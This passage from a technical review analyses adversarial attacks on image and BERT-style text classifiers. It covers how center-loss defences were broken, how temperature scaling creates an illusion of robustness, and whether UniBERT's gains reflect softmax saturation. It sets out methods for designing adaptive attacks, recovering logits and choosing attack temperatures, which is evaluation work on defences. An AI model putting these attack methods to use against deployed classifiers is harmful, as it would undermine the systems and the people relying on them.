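where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This average always grows with Δ and soon comes very close to Δ/2. For Δ = 4 it is 2.02.

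Chang and Wang acknowledged that real representations may not be Gaussian and that the covariance can differ between classes. Because the covariance can differ, they considered Δ impossible to calculate for real data, so they never measured it for UniBERT. Averaging the covariance over the classes would have given an approximate value.

A more serious gap is that the theorem concerns distances between feature vectors, the network's internal representations, whereas an attacker changes the input. Pang, Du and Zhu state that robustness in feature space leads to robustness in input space, but they give no bound connecting the two. A distance in feature space, like a logit gap, does not guarantee robustness to input changes unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

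Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, derive a guaranteed distance for each image that depends on the local Lipschitz constant of the network that computes the features. They also allow for features that are only roughly Gaussian. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and the assumed distribution is at most κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2), which is 10 percentage points for κ = 0.02. On CIFAR-10 they report 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5. But they estimate the local constant from samples, so these certificates are only as reliable as the estimate. They also start from an adversarially trained network, which probably accounts for some of the robustness.

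### Fixed centres and a squared distance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. Before training, they choose one centre for each class and never move it. All centres lie at the same distance from the origin, usually 10, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two classes get opposite ends of a line, three get the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four get those of a regular tetrahedron. For an image with feature vector z and correct class y, the loss is

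L = ½ · ‖z − μ_y‖².

The classifier predicts the class with the nearest centre. Its logits are the negative squared distances to the centres.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and two-dimensional features, and a photograph of a cat has the feature vector (7, 4).

| Class | Centre | Squared distance from (7, 4) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 0) | 25 | −25 |
| Dog | (−5, 8.66) | 166 | −166 |
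| Ship | (−5, −8.66) | 304 | −304 |

The Max-Mahalanobis center loss is 12.5, and training continues to pull the vector towards (10, 0). Cross-entropy on the same logits would be about 10⁻⁶¹, which leaves almost nothing to reduce. The multi-margin loss would be zero, because the logit gap of 141 exceeds UniBERT's margin of 100. The centres are fixed, so the network cannot reduce the center loss by enlarging a last matrix. But the loss does not limit the Lipschitz constants of the earlier layers, so they can still become steep.

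Pang and colleagues point out that minimising the loss is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 to each class, around that class's centre. If the fit were exact, the three classes above would have Δ = 17.3, and the average feature vector would be almost 8.7 away from the boundary between two classes.

Earlier theoretical work had found that learning a robust classifier can require many more training images than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues can't add images, but their loss packs the feature vectors of each class into a small region, which they expect to provide enough examples within that region. In d dimensions, the density around a vector with loss C is proportional to the number of training images with about that loss, divided by C to the power (d − 1)/2. With 64 dimensions, halving every loss would raise the density by a factor of billions. However,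 packing the vectors together adds no information about inputs between the training images. A slightly altered photograph can still have features near the wrong centre, even if those of the originals cluster tightly around the right one.

### The robustness they reported

Pang and colleagues tested the loss with projected gradient descent, using 50 steps and changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

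| Training | Clean accuracy | After untargeted attack | After targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | At most 1% |
| The group's 2018 method | 92.4% | 9.7% | At most 1% |
| Center loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Center loss | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Cross-entropy, adversarially trained | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% |

The center loss appeared to provide almost half the robustness of adversarial training against the untargeted attack, with little extra computation and almost no drop in clean accuracy. Random centres did somewhat worse than evenly spread ones. Combining the center loss with adversarial training raised accuracy under the untargeted attack by a further 1 to 6 points, depending on the adversarial training method.

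In 2018, the group reported 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the method in the second row, under an earlier iterative attack with a slightly larger limit. A year later, their own stronger attack reduced its accuracy to at most 9.7%. This result should have been a warning, but Chang and Wang do not mention it, although they cite the theorem from the 2018 paper.

Pang and colleagues called their attacks adaptive because the attacks used objectives based on the center loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. The targeted attack reduced the distance to the chosen wrong centre. The untargeted attack increased the distance from the correct centre, which does not necessarily change the label. In the example above, moving a feature vector from (11, 0) to (30, 0) raises the loss from 0.5 to 200, yet the vector is still closer to the cat centre than to any other. At the midpoint between the cat and dog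 centres, where the label is about to change, the loss is only 37.5. In their appendix, Pang and colleagues recommend a better objective for causing misclassification, which compares the distances to the correct centre and the nearest wrong one, but they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network. The average length was 0.07 with cross-entropy, 0.17 with the center loss and 0.68 with adversarial training. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, about ten times the average needed to fool the center-loss network. The comparison is rough because the Carlini-Wagner attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, but it suggested that most images had adversarial examples close by and that projected gradient descent was failing to find them.

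Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly altered images. Accuracy under this attack was 57% with 128 altered images per estimate and 37% with 8,192. They concluded that the network's robustness did not come merely from hidden gradients, because estimating the gradients worked no better than computing them directly. But both attacks used the same untargeted objective, so if that objective steered the search in the wrong direction, it would have weakened both.

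### The attack that broke it

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They included the center loss as an example of a defence that replaces cross-entropy in training. Its logits were near 0 for the predicted class and near −200 for the others. This gap follows from the geometry, since with ten classes and a radius of 10, the squared distance between any two centres is 222.

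With a logit gap of 222, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1 at ordinary precision. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then zero, so an attack that uses them has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 would lower the probability to 0.51 without changing any prediction. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, because the original attack had missed some altered images that fool the network.

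Their final attack no longer used cross-entropy. For each wrong class i, it minimised

‖z − μᵢ‖²,

and it counted as successful if it reached any of the wrong classes.

| Attack objective on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24% |
| Cross-entropy on divided logits | 18% |
| Squared distance to each wrong centre in turn | Under 0.5% |

Under the same perturbation limit as in the original tests, the defended network was no more robust than an ordinary one.

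Geometry may explain why dividing the logits was not enough. When all the wrong classes are about equally likely, the cross-entropy gradient pushes the feature vector towards the average of their centres. That path reaches the decision boundary at the origin, a distance of 10 from the correct centre, whereas a straight path from the correct centre to a single wrong centre reaches it after 7.5.

Tramèr and colleagues write that Pang and colleagues used cross-entropy in their original tests and did not try adaptive attacks. But Pang and colleagues' published paper describes adaptive objectives, including the same targeted objective that later broke the defence. The confusion may come from the group's public code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, because running an adaptive attack requires replacing cross-entropy by hand in a separate attack library.

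If the original targeted attack did use this objective, trying every wrong class could account for much of the difference. An image now counts as correct only if it withstands attacks aimed at all nine wrong classes, instead of just one. The attempts on one image are not independent, but if they were, and each left 26.6% of images correct, almost none would survive all nine. Tramèr and colleagues did not measure the effect of the extra targets separately from that of the objective.

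Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publication. Twelve teams confirmed the results and one did not reply. The paper does not name the team that did not reply, so it is unclear whether Pang and colleagues accepted the finding.

### How to design an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues first read each defence's paper and code to find the part that the defence depended on. For the center loss, this was the comparison of distances to fixed centres. Another defence combined many networks, each producing one digit of a binary code for the class. Its code applied a squashing function and then two logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unreliable. When the attack removed these operations and compared logits directly, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. It fell below 5% when the attack also targeted every wrong class, started from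 several random points and kept any success along the way.

An attack's objective should be easy to optimise. The developers of one defence had tested it with an attack that summed four objectives, which were hard to satisfy together because one could dominate the rest. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the network confidently misclassified, then moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed the defence's checks. This simpler attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

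The objective must also be consistent, meaning that a better value always gives a stronger attack. Increasing the distance from the correct centre is not consistent, as the example of (30, 0) shows, but reducing the distance to a wrong centre is, in the sense that matters. Once a vector's distance to the wrong centre is less than half the distance between two centres, the vector must receive the wrong label.

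Comparing an attack with simpler ones can reveal that its search has failed. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and adding steps should eventually make no difference. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the attacker can change the image without any real limit. The defence based on binary codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half its range. That much change can turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier can give only one label, so the attack must have been failing.

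Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their attacks into a standard test, because a developer can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks on image classifiers, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### What carries over to text

The choice of objective matters just as much for text. A word-substitution search can compare altered texts by any numerical score, not only the probability of the correct class. An attacker with access to the logits can rank substitutions by how much they reduce the logit gap, which still changes when the computed probability stays at exactly 1. If the classifier uses fixed centres, the attacker can choose the words that bring the feature vector closest to a wrong centre. Trying each wrong class separately would take three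 searches per text on AG News, but it adds nothing on Yelp, where there is only one wrong class.

An attacker who sees only probabilities can't recover the logits once a probability has been rounded to 1. They need either a search that uses only labels or a substitute model whose adversarial texts also fool the target.

Gradient steps don't transfer directly to text, because replacing a word moves the input by a fixed and often large distance. The gradient at the original word may predict the effect of the replacement badly, so the attacker has to run the classifier on each promising replacement. Gradients can still help choose which words to replace, which *WADBERT* suggests is why the gradient-based A2T-MLM has a high success rate.

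The checks need adapting too. A wider search, such as beam search, takes the place of more gradient steps. To test whether the search works, the attacker can temporarily remove every restriction on replacements. Accuracy should then fall to almost zero, because any text can become a copy of one that the classifier assigns to another class. The real test must use the original restrictions, since otherwise a stronger attack might succeed only by using replacements that change the correct label.

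Text also allows an exact check that images do not. If a text has only three replaceable words with ten permitted substitutes each, an attacker can try all 1,330 altered versions. If none changes the label, the text is robust to those substitutions, whatever search an attacker uses.

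## Temperature scaling: higher post-attack accuracy with unchanged predictions

When Tramèr and colleagues divided the center-loss network's logits by a large constant, their attack found adversarial images it had missed. Conversely, dividing an undefended text classifier's logits by a small number hides adversarial examples, so the classifier looks well defended even though it still makes the same mistakes.

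### One division after training

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film-review texts labelled positive or negative. After training, they added a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the predicted class never changes. A temperature well below 1 pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and a very high temperature gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. Raina and colleagues attacked each version with the default TextAttack settings for BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. They repeated the test on AG News.

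| DeBERTa classifier | Clean accuracy | After BAE | After TextFooler | After PWWS | After DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Film reviews, low temperature | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Film reviews, very high temperature | 89.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| AG News, ordinary | 93.8% | 78.5% | 31.6% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
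| AG News, low temperature | 93.8% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| AG News, very high temperature | 93.8% | 81.1% | 59.2% | 70.8% | 75.7% |

A low temperature tripled accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews, and on AG News it brought post-attack accuracy to within 9 points of clean accuracy. Accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews also rose for BERT, from 21.0% to 45.8%, and for RoBERTa, from 17.0% to 53.6%.

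The ordinary and low-temperature classifiers are the same network with the same decision boundary, so the gain is not real. Every altered review that fools the ordinary version also fools the low-temperature version, so both have an accuracy of 17.8% on the reviews TextFooler altered to attack the ordinary version. Raina and colleagues call such a gain an illusion of robustness.

### How TextAttack scores an altered text

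TextFooler and the other attacks in TextAttack begin with the classifier's raw outputs. If the outputs for a text do not already add up to 1, the library applies softmax to them. TextAttack then gives the altered text the score

1 − probability of the correct class

and the search looks for texts with higher scores.

In exact arithmetic the score is always above zero, but computers round. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before computing softmax, which doesn't change the result. For two classes and a logit gap g, the probability of the correct class is then

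p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

Most neural networks run in single precision, which stores 24 binary digits of a number. The next number after 1 that this format can hold is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. If exp(−g) is smaller than half that step, the sum 1 + exp(−g) rounds to 1, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the score exactly 0. This happens once g exceeds 24 · ln 2, or about 16.6. With three equally close rival classes, as can happen on AG News, the threshold can be as high as 17.7. Beyond a gap of about 17, softmax is saturated, and the attack gets the same score for a gap of 20 as for a gap of 60.

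Dividing the logits by T multiplies the gap between them by 1/T. With a gap of 5, an ordinary classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.993, and the search can still easily measure changes in that probability. At any temperature below 0.3, the same text has a score of 0.

### A greedy search in which every score is zero

When the classifier returned ordinary probabilities, an attack changed its prediction for the review "The acting was superb and the story moved me" in two swaps. The table shows the same texts at a temperature of 0.05.

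| Text submitted | Gap at T = 1 | Score | Gap at T = 0.05 | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 3.18 | 0.04 | 63.6 | 0 |
| Without "superb" | 0.90 | 0.29 | 17.9 | 0 |
| "superb" → "terrific" | 1.27 | 0.22 | 25.3 | 0 |
| "terrific" kept, "moved" → "stirred" | −0.16 | 0.54 | −3.2 | 0.96 |

The last text still fools the classifier, but the search no longer reaches it. Deleting any one word gives a score of 0, so the ranking of the words is arbitrary. The choice of replacement matters more. In the pseudocode that Jin and colleagues published for TextFooler, the attack keeps a swap that does not flip the label only if it lowers the classifier's confidence. Replacing "superb" with "terrific" leaves the confidence unchanged, so the attack goes back to "superb".

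When the attack reaches "moved", it tries "stirred" in a review that still contains "superb". If the effects of the two swaps on the gap are additive, the gap is now about 1.75 at the ordinary temperature and 35 at the low one, so the attack discards "stirred" as well. It stops after the last word with the original review unchanged, and the evaluation counts the review as robust.

A saturated classifier thus reduces TextFooler to trying one swap at a time. The attack can still succeed if a single swap flips the label, but it can't combine swaps that each move the prediction only partway towards another label. TextAttack bases its word-ranking search on TextFooler's and runs PWWS with the same search and scoring rule. If every synonym scores 0, the products that PWWS uses to order the words are all 0 too. Greedy searches that always take the highest-scoring candidate, even without an improvement,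 would instead collect arbitrary swaps on ties, some of which might flip the label by luck.

This account fits the differences between the datasets. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in film reviews and 22.0% in AG News items, or about three words per review and nine per news item. An attack that can't combine swaps should therefore fail more often on news. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the correctly classified film reviews survived TextFooler at the low temperature, compared with 90% of the news items. On a collection of tweets labelled with six emotions, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%, perhaps because a single word often reveals the emotion. BAE may have gained little from combining swaps because just one of its swaps can apparently reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when it replaced "powerful" with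 "short".

### Rounding or noise?

Raina and colleagues instead argue that the effect arises because an extremely confident classifier lets the attack observe only a narrow range of probabilities, which makes the signal very noisy. As evidence, they ranked the words of each film review by importance, once with the ordinary classifier and once at the low temperature. The rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical orders.

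A narrow range alone can't produce that result for TextFooler. With two classes, the probability of the correct class rises with the logit gap at every temperature, so a text with a smaller gap always has a higher score. TextFooler uses only the order of the scores. In exact arithmetic, it would rank the words in the same order, choose the same swaps and reach the same 17.8% at any temperature, and the correlation would be 1. Rounding breaks the comparison by turning different scores into equal ones. The argument is weaker for PWWS, whose saliency weights depend on the size of the differences as well as their order.

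The low-temperature classifier's average confidence on unmodified reviews was 99.98%, which is compatible with saturation on almost all of them. Over about 1,070 test reviews, the shortfall from full confidence adds up to a probability of only about 0.2. A single review close to the decision boundary could account for all of it, with the confidence on every other review exactly 1. Raina and colleagues do not state the temperature, so the share of exact ties in their experiment is unknown.

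Rounding also explains why a very high temperature did little on film reviews. The average confidence there was 50.00007%, and single precision has about twelve distinct numbers between 50% and that value. The search could therefore still distinguish large differences from small ones, so accuracy under TextFooler rose by only 3 points.

With four classes, a high temperature causes a second problem, which has nothing to do with rounding. The probability of the correct class c is then approximately

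p_c ≈ ¼ · (1 + (y_c − ȳ)/T),

where ȳ is the average of the four logits. The score now depends on the average of the rivals instead of the closest one. Suppose one swap raises the closest rival's logit by 1 and another raises the most distant rival's by 1.5. The second swap gets the better score, although only the first brings the label closer to flipping. This may be why a very high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler by almost 28 points on AG News.

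### The same illusion by accident

Few developers would deliberately deploy a classifier with an unusual temperature. Raina and colleagues came across the effect while testing a form of adversarial training called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi-AT. One of them, Volkan Cevher, had helped to develop it for images. Training against only one perturbation of each example can make the network more vulnerable to others, so DDi-AT finds several and combines their gradients into one descent direction. For text, Raina and colleagues perturbed the word vectors, using three perturbations of three gradient steps each.

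The trained model had an accuracy of 87.9% on clean reviews and 56.5% under TextFooler. Its average confidence was 99.97% on clean reviews and 99.91% on reviews altered by PWWS, while an ordinary classifier's confidence fell from 97.1% to 86.0% on altered reviews.

The cause was a step that rescales the combined gradient to length 1 before each weight update. Without this step, DDi-AT's average confidence on clean reviews was 97.0%, close to that of ordinary training. With gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens only gradients above a set length, it was 97.2%. When Raina and colleagues added the rescaling to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%.

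They do not explain why rescaling has this effect. One possible reason is that, under cross-entropy loss, a batch of texts that the model already classifies correctly and confidently produces a small gradient, so it normally changes the weights little. Rescaling makes that gradient as long as the one from a batch full of mistakes, so training keeps driving the logits apart long after the predictions are right.

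### Two ways to restore the signal

An attacker who has the logits can undo the effect of temperature scaling by dividing them by a temperature of their own. They attack this rescaled copy and then submit the adversarial texts to the original classifier. Both have the same decision boundary, so every text that fools the copy also fools the original. Raina and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the temperature.

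The simpler one is standard calibration, which makes a classifier's confidence match how often it is right. It uses gradient descent to find the temperature that minimises the average cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled clean texts, and it needs no attack. For a classifier that is nearly always certain but wrong on 11% of reviews, that loss is very high, so the fitted temperature is well above 1. In the example, a temperature of 20 would shrink the gap of 63.6 back to 3.18.

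The table compares accuracy with and without this step. PGD training perturbs word vectors by repeated gradient steps, and ASCC allows only perturbations that are mixtures of a word's synonym vectors.

| Film-review classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler, fitted temperature | PWWS | PWWS, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
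| Ordinary training, rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD training, rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |

DDi-AT's lead over the ordinary classifier under TextFooler fell from almost 39 points to half a point. The calibrated figures in the last row match those of ASCC without rescaled gradients to two decimals under all four attacks, including the spread between runs. Two separately trained sets of models are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the numbers may have been reused by mistake. The other rows do not depend on them.

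Calibration barely affects classifiers without the problem. It changed accuracy under TextFooler by at most 0.03 points for the ordinary classifier and four forms of adversarial training without rescaled gradients. The largest genuine gain among those four was also small, with training on DeepWordBug examples raising accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 22.4%. Without calibration, all the defences with illusory gains would have ranked far above the best real one.

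Developers who rely on uncalibrated accuracy can choose the wrong settings. Raina and colleagues varied the number of perturbations and gradient steps in DDi-AT and measured accuracy under PWWS each time.

| Perturbations per text | Gradient steps | PWWS | PWWS, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.6% | 28.1% |
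| 5 | 7 | 31.7% | 29.9% |

The worst setting ranked first in the uncalibrated figures, and one of the better settings ranked last. These figures also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 21 points in some rows.

Fitting a temperature on clean texts failed for the classifier with the very high temperature. Its accuracy under TextFooler stayed at about 22%, and its average confidence was still 50.00004% after the fit. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right value is harder to find because it must lie between 0 and 1. More specifically, the loss is almost flat around the starting temperature of 1, so 5,000 gradient steps at their learning rate could hardly move the temperature towards the right value, which was on the order of a millionth. Trying successive powers of ten would probably have worked.

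The second method avoids the problem by choosing the temperature that makes an attack most successful. It runs DeepWordBug on validation texts at one temperature, then at ten times that value to see which direction helps, and uses a standard one-dimensional search to approach the most effective temperature. Accuracy under TextFooler then fell to 17.8% for both the high and the low temperature, and to 18.9% for DDi-AT. The temperature found with DeepWordBug therefore also worked for attacks that swap whole words.

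The second method takes much longer because each temperature tested requires a full attack on the validation texts. Against a commercial service, it would also require many near-identical queries, which the operator might notice, whereas fitting on clean texts needs only ordinary-looking ones. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least the simple fit on clean texts.

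Platt scaling, which adjusts the logits more flexibly than a single temperature, worked less reliably. Accuracy under TextFooler was 34.6% for the low-temperature classifier, with a standard deviation of 18 points, and 70.3% for the high-temperature one, where it made the illusion of robustness far worse. Only a method that preserves the order of the logits guarantees that adversarial texts for the adjusted copy also fool the original.

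### Why transferred attacks were a weaker test

An evaluator could instead use a static attack, which tests the defended model on texts made to fool an ordinary classifier. This attack doesn't require a temperature or the defended model's logits. Raina and colleagues tried it on DDi-AT.

| Attack on DDi-AT | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
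| Transferred from the ordinary classifier | 48.9% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Direct, fitted temperature | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Transferred texts lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did for three of the four attacks, which shows that the direct attacks had missed some texts that the model misclassifies. But accuracy was still around 50%, and under BAE the transferred texts were less effective than the direct attack.

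A greedy search stops as soon as the label flips. In the worked example it stopped at a probability of 0.46, barely past the boundary. A separately trained model has a slightly different boundary, so it classifies many of these texts correctly. Si and colleagues saw the same effect with two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Low accuracy on transferred texts therefore proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but high accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do against a search run on it directly. The rescaled copy avoids this problem because its boundary is identical to the original model's.

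### Ordinary overconfidence and its measurement

Rescaled gradients may not be the only cause of extreme confidence. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, compared small and large fine-tuned transformers with logistic regression, an older and well-calibrated method. The transformers classified texts better but were still markedly overconfident. Common measures of calibration partly hid this because, when a classifier is nearly always right, its correct predictions dominate the average and severe overconfidence on the few errors hardly shows. On some measures, the transformers even appeared better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues propose a score that gives correct and incorrect predictions balanced weight.

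Ordinary overconfidence does not stop an attack. The undefended DeBERTa classifier had an average confidence of 97.1% and was right on 89.0% of reviews, yet fitting a temperature did not help TextFooler. A probability of 0.97, or even 0.9999, still changes measurably when a word changes. The illusion of robustness arises only when probabilities round to 1, and a calibration measure averaged over a test set detects them poorly. Counting how many altered texts receive a score of exactly 0 during an attack would be more direct.

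### Limits of the evidence

Raina and colleagues tested only encoder models like BERT, so they did not establish whether generative language models used as classifiers show the same effect. They left out generative models partly because these had no clear advantage in classification. On film reviews, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B reached 88.9% with five examples in its prompt, about the same as the far smaller DeBERTa.

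All four attacks use probabilities to guide a greedy search. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted class, which temperature doesn't change, so it would give the same result before and after scaling. This makes it a useful check on a defence suspected of only appearing robust. Calibration removes only one kind of obstacle to an attack, so even if post-attack accuracy stays high after a temperature fit, a different search might still succeed.

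Both remedies require the logits, which the developer of a defence always has but an outside attacker may not. Probabilities can sometimes be used instead. Although the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 at a gap of about 17, the probability of a wrong class is close to 0, and single precision stores such numbers accurately down to about 10⁻³⁸. An attacker who receives every class probability at full precision can therefore recover logit differences up to about 87 by taking logarithms. For the same reason, TextAttack could avoid most ties by adding up the probabilities of the wrong classes instead of subtracting the correct one from 1, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic. Probabilities would not suffice if a service rounded them to a few decimals, or if the gap were even wider, such as UniBERT's average of about 102.

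## Testing whether UniBERT's gains could be an illusion

UniBERT's average logit gap on Yelp is so wide that most changes to it are lost when the logits are converted to single-precision probabilities. Chang and Wang probably ran their attacks in TextAttack, since they cite its default similarity threshold, and TextAttack would have made this conversion. The attacks would then have been searching for words that lower a probability that had been rounded to exactly 1.

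If so, some attacks may have failed because they had no signal to guide their search, even though adversarial texts existed. This is an inference from published numbers. There seems to be no independent re-test of UniBERT, and Chang and Wang do not report the scores their attacks received. Their code is public, but anyone without the trained weights would have to repeat the pretraining.

### How far UniBERT is past saturation

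With two classes, softmax saturates at a logit gap of about 16.6, which corresponds to a distance of 11.8 from the decision boundary.

| Yelp reviews classified correctly | BERT | UniBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the boundary | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Mean logit gap | 8.6 | 102.4 |
| Attack score at that gap, exact | 0.00018 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Attack score at that gap, as computed | 0.00018 | 0 |

BERT's score is about 3,000 times the smallest difference from 1 that single precision can store, so the search can detect quite small changes. UniBERT's score, however, stays at 0 until a swap, or several together, closes 84% of the gap.

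Almost every review starts out saturated. UniBERT's distances have a mean of 72.4 and a variance of 4.4, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most 4.4 / (72.4 − 11.8)² = 0.12% of the 950 reviews, or one review, can have a distance below 11.8. Computing softmax in double precision, with 53 binary digits instead of 24, would raise the saturation threshold only to a gap of 36.7.

In the text of the dissertation, Chang gives mean distances of 71.5 for UniBERT and 5.8 for BERT. These differ slightly from the distances in its table but lead to the same conclusion. Neither version includes distances for AG News or SNLI. Since both tasks also used ε = 100, a well-trained model should be saturated there too.

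### Results that fit an illusion

The ablation results match what saturation would produce. The multi-margin loss alone brought most of the gain, and orthogonal weights trained with cross-entropy did not improve robustness. Cross-entropy usually leaves gaps between the logits that are narrow enough for the attack's search to measure. If the orthogonal matrices made the logits much less sensitive to word swaps, they should have helped at least a little without the wide margin.

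UniBERT's results also resemble those of an undefended classifier at a low temperature. The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that were still classified correctly after each attack, calculated from the accuracies reported by Chang and Wang and by Raina and colleagues.

| Texts | Change to the classifier | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT → UniBERT | 14% → 89% | 34% → 93% |
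| AG News | DeBERTa → low temperature | 34% → 90% | 45% → 94% |
| Yelp reviews | BERT → UniBERT | 3% → 81% | 4% → 81% |
| Film reviews | DeBERTa → low temperature | 20% → 61% | 23% → 67% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | BERT → UniBERT | 4% → 20% | 2% → 25% |
| Tweets | DeBERTa → low temperature | 6% → 18% | 13% → 31% |

On AG News, dividing the logits by a small number gave almost the same figures as UniBERT. Both changes helped much less on texts where a single word can decide the label, such as tweets about emotions and pairs of short sentences. Saturation stops TextFooler from combining swaps, so it offers little protection where one swap is enough. The comparison is rough because the models differ and only AG News appears in both studies. Real robustness could also be lower on SNLI, where a permitted swap may change the correct label.

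UniBERT's architecture also suggests that scaling contributed to the gap. Between the classifier matrix and the final projection, the network applies tanh, which limits each of 768 values to between −1 and 1. Apart from a small constant, the gap between two logits therefore cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns of the final matrix. Fine-tuning normally starts that matrix with random weights of standard deviation 0.02, which puts the limit at about 17. BERT's average gap is below this limit, but UniBERT's is so far above it that its final matrix must have grown at least sixfold, which amplifies every perturbation that reaches it.

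Chang and Wang's normalised distance, the mean divided by the variance, cannot rule out such scaling because it depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing BERT's logits by ten would raise it from 5 to about 50, three times UniBERT's value, without changing any prediction.

### Results that point to real robustness

Saturation makes adversarial texts harder to find, but it cannot make a successful attack look like a failure. TextAttack determines success from the predicted label, which rounding does not affect. Even if every score is 0, TextFooler still tries each permitted replacement for each word and stops if one flips the label. For a review with 50 replaceable words and ten permitted synonyms for each, that is up to 500 tests.

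If the search discards swaps that do not improve the score, as in TextFooler's published pseudocode, UniBERT's 75.9% on Yelp means that no single permitted swap changes the label of those reviews. This would be a real property, but BERT may also withstand most single swaps, since TextFooler changed about nine words per AG News item to defeat it. Chang and Wang did not test BERT against single swaps, so the size of UniBERT's advantage is unknown.

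The strongest evidence against a pure illusion is that adding orthogonal weights to the multi-margin loss raised post-attack accuracy by 12 to 21 points, or by 5 to 15 points as a share of correctly classified texts. The models with and without these weights were both trained with ε = 100. If both reached that margin, both were fully saturated, so the flat score cannot explain why one withstood more attacks. Orthogonal attention may really have reduced the number of single swaps that flip the label.

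But the model without orthogonal weights may not have reached the margin on every text. Its low clean accuracy suggests that training went badly, and reviews with gaps below 17 would have given the attacks a usable score. Chang and Wang measured distances only for BERT and UniBERT. Measuring them for this third model would show whether its gaps were narrower or more uneven.

UniBERT's internal vectors also changed less under TextFooler, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 after layer 11, compared with 0.77 for BERT. Saturation could artificially raise UniBERT's average, because if an attack discards every swap when none improves the score, it ends with the original text, whose similarity to itself is 1.

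The published spread in similarity limits how many texts the attack can have left unchanged. If a fraction q of the texts changed and the rest had a similarity of exactly 1, a mean similarity of 1 − m implies a variance of at least m²(1 − q)/q. With m = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.07, q must be at least 25%, or 18% after allowing for rounding in the published figures. Only about 11% of the correctly classified AG News items changed their label under TextFooler. So if Chang and Wang compared the final texts of attacks on UniBERT, some attacks altered a text and still failed. In that case, the search could detect score changes on at least some texts, unless it accepts swaps that leave the score unchanged.

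### How similar are unrelated texts?

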